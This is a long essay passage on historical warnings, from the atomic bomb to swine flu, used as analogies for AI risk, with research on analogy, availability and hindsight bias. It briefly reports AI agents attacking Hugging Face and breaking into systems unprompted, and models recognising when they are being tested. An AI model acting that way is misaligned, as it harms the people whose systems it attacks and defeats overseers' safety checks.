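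A 1940 memorandum on a radioactive "super-bomb", written by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, was probably a more important warning. They argued that the only effective answer to a German bomb would be threatening to retaliate with one, so Britain should start making a bomb even if it never meant to attack with it. A committee of British physicists took up the idea, with Frisch and Peierls as consultants because refugees could not be members. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the committee's final report in the summer of 1941 significantly influenced the American programme. The Manhattan Project began that autumn.

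Szilárd, Frisch and Peierls were right that an atomic bomb could be built, but they overestimated the threat from the German programme, which never got far. Fear of that programme helped to start the American one, and the Soviet Union accelerated its own work after the United States used its bombs. A warning that officials act on can therefore bring about the danger it describes. The physicists' advice was still reasonable when they gave it, because nobody outside Germany knew how little the Germans would achieve.

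The same history can support an argument against slowing AI down. Hendrycks and colleagues compare companies' current efforts to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, with the Manhattan Project. They conclude that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the competition between states. They want governments to keep advanced chips from terrorists, use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces, and deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

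### Warnings from inside the Manhattan Project

By 1944 some of the physicists were asking for restraint. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiating international control before an arms race began. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

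In June 1945 Szilárd and several colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory produced the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck. According to the CERN Courier, their main concerns were the bombing of a Japanese city and the long-term problem of controlling nuclear materials and inspecting for cheating. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it in war. The government's scientific panel, whose members included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the report, according to the Nuclear Museum. The rejection gave expert support to officials who wanted to use the bomb.

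The scientists were better at forecasting than at getting what they asked for. Several warned that there was no atomic secret to keep and that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the American monopoly to last much longer and convinced President Harry Truman that it would. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

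Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for much of this mistake. Groves controlled the information, silenced scientists who disagreed, and won arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. Even military planners lacked key information. In January 1946 they wrote a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Anyone who listens to AI insiders should be wary of claims, whether reassuring or alarming, that rest on evidence nobody else is allowed to see.

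### A brief opening for radical plans

After Hiroshima the scientists took their case to the public. In 1946 they published *One World or None*, a book of essays by Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilárd and others. In one essay the physicist Philip Morrison imagined what a single atomic bomb would do to New York.

Some officials were ready to listen. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a State Department plan that Oppenheimer had largely drafted. He and his colleagues did not believe that inspections alone would work, so they proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the arrangement broke down.

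Bernard Baruch, a financier, changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", he told the delegates (Williams, 2005). The earlier plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, with no right of veto for the great powers. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up almost nothing until later and could easily withdraw. The Soviet Union proposed instead destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

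Plans like these would normally have seemed absurd. Zaidi and Dafoe think they got a hearing because the bomb was so spectacular and because a terrible war had left people feeling that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already founding new international institutions, and the scientists were prestigious and well organised. But support was shallow. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans surveyed did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% doubted that the country could keep it for long. News of Soviet spies the following February made cooperation much less popular.

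Zaidi and Dafoe believe the negotiations would have failed for any of several reasons. The scientists also made a technical mistake. Oppenheimer thought engineers could "denature" uranium so that it would work in a power station but not in a bomb. He was wrong, although he was probably the best-qualified person in the world to advise on the question. Plans to slow AI until tests show it to be safe could have a similar flaw, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

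### Uses that do not need a close likeness

Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works on AI and nuclear history covers these years and the decades after. Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case, then followed up their references. She sorted the works into four groups: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

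Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two cases aren't closely alike. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, based their proposal for mutual threats of sabotage on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither side would attack because the other could destroy it in return. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its security, so an AI company shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead. People with bold plans for AI can also point to the officials who considered handing the bomb to an international authority in 1946.

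This finding is about how researchers use the comparison and does not show that their conclusions are right. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory. The 43 therefore probably include few people who think the nuclear case has nothing to teach, although she answers some who hold that view.

Critics object to the comparison because AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. Private companies build AI, software is hard to detect, and people disagree about the risks. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth little to a country that can already survive an attack and strike back. Nobody yet knows where the advantage from better AI would level off.

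Most of these objections count more against remedies copied from nuclear policy than against the warnings. Inspectors can look for uranium, but anyone with a copy of a trained model can send it around the world. Some researchers therefore want to control the advanced chips that developers need, which only a few companies make. Chip controls would help much less after someone released or stole a finished model.

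The disagreement about risks weakens the AI researchers' warnings, because the atomic scientists had stronger evidence. By 1940 they had measurements of fission, and after August 1945 everyone knew what the bomb did. AI researchers are warning about systems that don't exist yet. Their position is closer to Szilárd's in 1934. He could explain how a chain reaction would work but could not produce one, so a sensible colleague could have doubted him even though he was right.

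### From one sentence to a resignation

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement compared these risks only in importance. It gave no probability or date and proposed no policy, which helps explain why business rivals could all sign it. The Franck Report was much easier to reject because its signers had made a specific request.

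AI insiders made more specific requests in 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

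Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". This is very like the reasoning of 1939, with rival developers in place of Germany. Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies, especially after the Hugging Face attack, but he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

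Evan Hubinger then backed him publicly. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure was his personal view and that he considered the risk from today's models low.

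Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both estimates may be sincere, but nobody has a way to show which is more accurate. They are mainly useful as evidence that people who work on these systems every day consider extinction a serious possibility.

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was his fear that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet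 with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because studying the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

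In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) nevertheless called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Do the builders gain from their warnings?

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a call for slower development in June 2026, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic is already winning the race and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes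 serious harm more likely, but he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, a question that remains even if Amodei is completely sincere.

Amodei's first essay gives the suspicion some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A slowdown that preserves the current order benefits whoever is ahead. Baruch's plan had the same weakness, and one study Hatz reviewed concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times has made a similar accusation against Amodei. President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

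Defenders of the insiders reply that some are testifying against their own interest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares in the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but the ban he suggested would hardly have raised their price. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. This admission makes him more credible, but it also means that his worst fear is a forecast.

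Company heads have given up less, or at least it is harder to tell what they have given up. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that going public in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* acknowledges that OpenAI might have planned the delay anyway, and reports that Anthropic's own preparations continued. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. A company takes a real risk when it admits outside evaluators, who may find something embarrassing. If it instead calls for a slowdown that begins only when competitors join, it gives up very little until then.

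A warning is more likely to be sincere if the person had little reason to give it without believing it. An executive trying to impress investors might well exaggerate what AI can do, but is much less likely to want a senior researcher to announce that the company has no plan for controlling it. Hubinger and Coxon almost certainly mean what they say, but that doesn't make them right. Szilárd was just as sincere in his fear of a German atomic bomb, which Germany never came close to building.

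Support from colleagues adds less weight to the warnings than it seems to, because people who fear AI are more likely to join a company known for caution. Coxon has said that this reputation drew him to Anthropic. The size of Coxon's audience adds even less. His posts had more than 100 million views within days, whereas Jan Leike's nearly identical resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to the public having turned against data centres in the meantime.

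The atomic scientists could not have stopped the bomb in 1945. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, discusses a report in which Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that Szilárd and his colleagues failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco isn't fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably affect a decision, but he agrees that anyone who wants influence has to understand the institutions involved. Coxon, in much the same position as the Franck Report's signers, could do little more than object and leave.

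Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is more like Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research and proposed in November 1945 that the United States give up its bombs in stages. People can therefore judge Amodei's warning partly by whether Anthropic holds back a model when its tests look bad and whether it lets outside evaluators publish what they find.

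## Why a remembered disaster persuades and later looks foreseeable

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb or the attacks of 11 September usually pick a case that comes to mind and seems to fit. They seldom review other past disasters to find the closest match. Psychologists have studied why this happens and how knowing the outcome of a past case changes the way people see it.

### What brings a past case to mind

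Dedre Gentner, the psychologist who defines analogy as a likeness of relations, studied this with Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus in experiments published in 1993. Volunteers read a set of short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrow has no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at her again.

About a week later, the volunteers read new stories and wrote down any old ones they remembered. Some read about an eagle who gives a hunter feathers. The hunter then uses them on an arrow and kills the eagle with it. Others read about a small country that makes excellent computers. A neighbour fires missiles at it, but they are badly aimed and miss. The country offers to sell the neighbour computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again.

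The story about the eagle reminded people of the story about the hawk far more often than the one about the small country did. But when volunteers judged how well one story supported conclusions about another, they preferred the small-country story, in which the same causes lead to the same result as in the hawk story. So people tend to recall a case because of superficial similarities, and notice how its causes and effects are related only if they stop to compare.

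E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* similarly argues that, in politics, people mistake the salient features of past events for the significant ones. The salient features of August 2001 are a memo with a chilling title and a president at his ranch. The "Routine" label on the request to find Khalid al Mihdhar is much less memorable, but it had more to do with why the hijackers succeeded.

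### Irrelevant reminders and real wars

Thomas Gilovich showed that surface features can change people's advice as well as their memories. In one experiment in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science undergraduates what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. Some students read a version with hints of the Second World War, in which officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, refugees fled in boxcars, and the expected attack was called a "blitzkrieg". Others read a version with hints of Vietnam. The briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war, refugees fled in small boats, and the attack was called a "quickstrike".

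Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, although the name of a briefing room has no bearing on whether force will work. Gilovich found the same tendency among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who rated invented players more highly when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. These experiments were small, and the students faced no consequences for giving careless advice about an imaginary country.

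In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong argues that officials with a great deal to lose made similar mistakes. He interviewed senior officials and read declassified documents about the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965, and concluded that leaders use historical comparisons both to think and to sell decisions they have already made.

His best evidence is how closely the comparison with Korea fits the option President Johnson chose. Officials concluded from the Korean War that American troops could stop a communist takeover, but also that China might join in if they went too far, as it had in 1950. This helps to explain why Johnson escalated gradually when some advisers wanted much heavier bombing. An excuse invented afterwards would not explain that choice, because it would have justified either option.

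The reasoning was often poor, however. George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred the comparison with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. He also pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, and that neither was true of South Vietnam. Most of his colleagues kept using the comparison with Korea.

Khong's conclusion may not hold for all politicians. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, studied how members of Congress made decisions about Iraq in 1991. Contrary to much of the literature, they found little sign that those decisions were shaped by comparisons with Vietnam and with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, lists leaders who invoked Munich over Korea, Suez, the Cuban missiles,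 Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. Someone who applies the same lesson to five such different crises probably pays little attention to their differences.

Historical comparisons do persuade the public, but less than their popularity with speechwriters suggests. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. When the president justified the policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Analogies were more persuasive than appeals to gut feeling, but no more persuasive than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice.

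A test with a real leader's words was less encouraging. In *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), Anil Menon and three colleagues showed people in four countries excerpts from speeches by Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. Americans read his comparisons of the Russian invasion with Pearl Harbor and 11 September. The excerpts stirred their emotions but did not make them more willing to help Ukraine. Support rose only in Israel, where people already thought their government was doing too little. These results give some reason to doubt that mentioning 11 September will win support for AI policy.

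### Ease of recall, and dread

Availability is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's name for the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, published in 1973, volunteers heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 volunteers who said which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

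How easily people remember examples can affect their judgment more than how many they remember. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) asked some people to recall four events from childhood and others to recall twelve. Those who recalled twelve were more likely to conclude that they had forgotten large parts of their childhood, because the task had felt difficult. The effect weakened when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on the task instead of their memories. A speaker who names two notorious ignored warnings may therefore be more convincing than one who makes the audience think of ten.

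Availability, the ease with which an event comes to mind, is often a sensible guide to how common the event is, since common events are usually easier to remember. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, such as television pictures of burning towers. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans drove long distances to avoid flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year.

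No one can remember an AI catastrophe, so the availability heuristic should lead people to underrate the danger. A comparison with 2001 gives them a vivid memory to use instead. This may correct their judgment or distort it, depending on how likely an AI catastrophe is, which they can't learn from remembering 2001.

A second habit makes this worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a clear example in 2001, when they asked students what they would pay to avoid a loss:

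| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The typical student would pay 18 times as much to avoid the near-certain loss of money as the unlikely one. To avoid the shock, the typical student would pay less than 50% more when it was near-certain than when it was unlikely, though it was 99 times as likely. Students who dreaded the shock seem to have cared mainly about whether it could happen at all.

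This is a particular danger when people choose a comparison for the size of the disaster. Hatz notes that arguments for comparing AI with nuclear weapons often rest on the size of the potential harm. Two technologies could each kill millions and still differ greatly in how likely they are to do so.

Still, it is reasonable to take a very severe danger seriously at a lower probability than a mild one. The philosopher Huw Price defends this view in *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and discuss present risks. His argument is sound as a reason to investigate. To distinguish this reasoning from probability neglect, one can ask the worried person what they would do if the risk turned out to be a hundred times smaller. If they would do exactly the same thing, they are probably reacting only to the image of the disaster.

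Those who dismiss the danger have biases too. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, names optimism bias, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself, and the financial interest many AI researchers have in believing that their work is safe. He compares the industry with tobacco and oil companies that played down the harm they did. This is a fair point about motives, but it is another argument from a remembered scandal and has the same weakness. Cigarettes would have caused cancer whether or not tobacco executives lied about it, and a motive to play down the risks of AI doesn't show that those risks are real.

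### Experiments on warnings about AI

Alarming material about AI changes what people say about it, at least immediately afterwards. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. In two of the experiments, the catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which critics had feared they would. People still rated those immediate harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

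Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a warning analogy in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers, including a passage suggesting that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. For the second, the results were about 37 times more likely if confidence had changed than if it hadn't.

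The result for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, and opinions about who is responsible for harm hardly changed. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from the nuclear comparison, because participants also read a lot of other material about AI's dangers. The researchers compared participants' answers only with the ones they gave before reading, so some participants may simply have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

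People who already know the arguments are harder to persuade. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 listeners gave before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI development goes largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

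Soares gave the talk and helped write the study, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The pattern is still plausible, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* also reports only a slight increase in AI experts' concern after they read texts on safety, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts may resist persuasion because they have thought of good objections, or because they have a position to defend.

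Getting people to act is harder still. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction came in between, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers want to mobilise the public and were looking for effective slogans. A message can do badly in such a comparison and still change some minds.

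They also suggest that the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, succeeded because millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, a remembered disaster might persuade people whom an abstract argument does not. They didn't test this with AI. A simple experiment could test it by giving two groups the same account of AI's dangers, adding the story of August 2001 for one, and asking both how likely the dangers are and what governments should do.

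Researchers have tried making the danger personal instead. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which volunteers worked with an AI tool that produced personalised scenarios about distant policy risks. The risks then felt closer to them, but the paper warns that the technique could make an invented risk feel just as close. Historical comparisons have the same problem, because anyone can write one for a danger that doesn't exist.

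### How knowing the ending changes the file

A warning analogy also relies on the belief that officials should have seen the past disaster coming. Baruch Fischhoff began to study such beliefs partly because of Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls that the book described how people blamed the navy's commander there for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

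Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, describes three experiments. In the first, Israeli students read 150 words about an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students were not told what had happened. The others read an extra sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as true, so most of them believed in an outcome that had never happened.

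Students who didn't know the ending gave the British, on average, a 34% chance of defeating the Gurkhas. Those who read the same passage but believed the British had won put the chance at 57%. Believing that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events, and in every one, people gave an outcome a higher chance if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. An outcome that seemed to have a 20% chance beforehand would seem afterwards to have had about a 33% chance.

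Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage was about British officers learning caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won thought this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as if they hadn't. They could barely do it, and still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't read one. In the third, students who had read an ending guessed how those who hadn't had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. The third experiment is the most relevant to disasters, because members of an inquiry have to judge what officials could have known at the time.

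Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a clear success with 890 people in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures from 1975 should be treated with some caution. The bias itself is much better established. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a modest effect overall.

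Hindsight changes how people read the memo of 6 August 2001. Readers today immediately notice the words about "preparations for hijackings". If al-Qaeda had instead blown up a federal building in New York with a truck bomb that September, they would notice the report of surveillance of federal buildings in New York and the telephone call about explosives. They would find it incredible that officials had done so little about either, and the line about hijackings would seem irrelevant. The memo fits both attacks about equally well, and its first readers had no way of knowing which to prepare for.

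Most people today also learn of the warnings from accounts written after the attacks. Meuer (2022) notes that hindsight bias occurs in written work, such as Wikipedia articles, as well as in people's heads. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged the problem, writing that the path of what happened is "so brightly lit that it places everything else more ...".

Officials can't excuse every failure by saying that their critics have the benefit of hindsight. The Minneapolis supervisor's remark about the World Trade Center and Richard Clarke's note to Rice in May both came before the attacks, and both deserved an answer at the time. They are better evidence of neglect than any pattern that investigators pieced together afterwards, although inquiries are also more likely to preserve the warnings that came true.

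Hindsight can also weaken the case for acting on AI. The evidence in the summer of 2001 was confusing, but people who believe the signs were obvious may expect the next real danger to look obvious too. Because the evidence about AI is confusing and experts disagree about it, these people may decide that the situation can't be like 2001. Fischhoff thought the most serious effect of hindsight bias was that people who underestimate how surprising the past was see little reason to change how they think about the future.

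### What a comparison can properly do

A comparison can help people imagine a possibility they haven't considered. Before 2001, many officials assumed that hijackers would want to bargain, and a single story about a suicide hijacking might have led someone to question that assumption. An official who has never imagined an AI system hiding its actions from its developers may also need a story to consider that possibility.

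But imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely, though imagining it had given them no new information. Someone who has just heard a gripping comparison should therefore wait before estimating the danger, and then look for evidence that doesn't come from the story.

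The second proper use of an analogy is to supply questions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns of an "analogy trap" in AI policy. Officials treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and each comparison reveals some problems and hides others. The paper accepts that institutions normally learn by analogy, and proposes treating some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, businesses and the state. That is also a comparison, so it will hide something too. Using several comparisons and asking what each one leaves out seems more practical, and is in the spirit of Neustadt and May's lists.

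There is some evidence that comparing cases helps people apply a principle the cases share. In 1999 Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Gentner gave business students two short negotiation cases that looked different but depended on the same principle. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to apply the principle in a later negotiation as those who studied them one at a time.

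Someone could make the same kind of comparison between the September 11 attacks and the Challenger launch. One involved terrorists and the other a rubber seal, but in both, worried people with relevant evidence told their immediate superiors, and their concerns never reached those with the most power to act. An AI company can check whether it has this problem by asking how an engineer's alarming test result would reach the person who approves a release, and who could block that result on the way.

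## False alarms, prevented disasters and the warnings nobody counts

Inquiries into disasters nearly always find that somebody gave a warning. When no disaster follows a warning, nobody holds an inquiry, so people soon forget most of these warnings. This selection effect makes warnings look more reliable than they are. It affects every analogy to a past warning, because people look for their examples among the disasters.

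### How much a warning adds

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1% of the dangers people suspect are real and lead to disaster. Experts warn about 95% of the real ones, but also about 20% of the unreal ones. Out of 10,000 suspected dangers, the numbers would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95 | 5 | 100 |
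| Not real | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,075 | 7,925 | 10,000 |

A historian who studies the 100 disasters will find that 95 of them followed a warning. But an official who receives a warning doesn't know which of the 2,075 it is, and only 95 of those are real, or about 4.6%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(real | warning) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 0.046

The warning is still informative, because it raises the estimated probability of disaster from 1% to 4.6%. Whether that justifies action depends on how bad the disaster would be and on the downsides of acting. But anyone who concludes that a disaster is nearly certain after a warning, because nearly every past disaster had an ignored one, overestimates the probability about twentyfold.

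These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how freely people give warnings. If experts warned about only 2% of unreal dangers, almost a third of the dangers they warned about would be real. If they warned about real and unreal dangers equally often, their warnings would carry no information. When judging a warning about AI, it therefore helps to know how plausible the danger was beforehand and how often similar warnings have been wrong, neither of which can be learned from a list of past disasters.

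### Swine flu, famine and the "electronic Pearl Harbor"

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza known as swine flu. One died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner list the reasons scientists had for taking the outbreak seriously. New strains tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. Two popular theories about cycles of influenza also suggested that a big epidemic was due.

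Scientists also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. This was probably a selection effect. They knew about the earlier strains because of the epidemics, and a strain that died out in one barracks would usually have gone unnoticed.

President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, saying, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." Russell Alexander, the doctor whose question Neustadt and May later adopted, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The officials in charge thought distributing it would then take too long. In the 1957 epidemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began. Meanwhile, British researchers gave the new virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that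 a pandemic was very unlikely.

About 40 million Americans were vaccinated against an epidemic that never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was affecting one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the campaign and later paid $83 million in compensation.

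Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm but doubt that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew in March 1976. That is a fair defence of Ford's decision to make the vaccine, but injecting people with it was harder to justify after months without a single new outbreak. Alexander's plan would have lost some time if an epidemic had come, but it would have harmed nobody if none did.

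Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, was much more certain of his warning. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed many people that decade, but far fewer than he had predicted. Farmers planted new high-yielding wheat and rice, and food production grew faster than the population, which has more than doubled since 1968.

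Ehrlich's warning probably did not spur people to prevent the famines he predicted. The new crops were already spreading in India and Pakistan when he published, and he had written that no emergency programme could succeed. Fear of overpopulation did have an effect in India, where officials sterilised millions of people during the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977, many of them against their will.

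Ehrlich named a decade, so people could check his forecast, but Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, gave no date when he warned in 1991 of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Lawson considers the record of cyberattacks over the next ten years lacklustre. Later attacks were more serious. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 malicious software called NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Still, no cyberattack on the United States in the three decades after Schwartau's warning did harm comparable to the attack on Pearl Harbor, which killed about 2,400 Americans.

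His warning was a false alarm for anyone who prepared for such an attack in the 1990s. It is harder to dismiss in 2026, when AI agents have broken into another company's systems without a human telling them to. But a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, so it deserves little credit if something like the event it predicted eventually happens.

### Iraq and the terrorists' weapons

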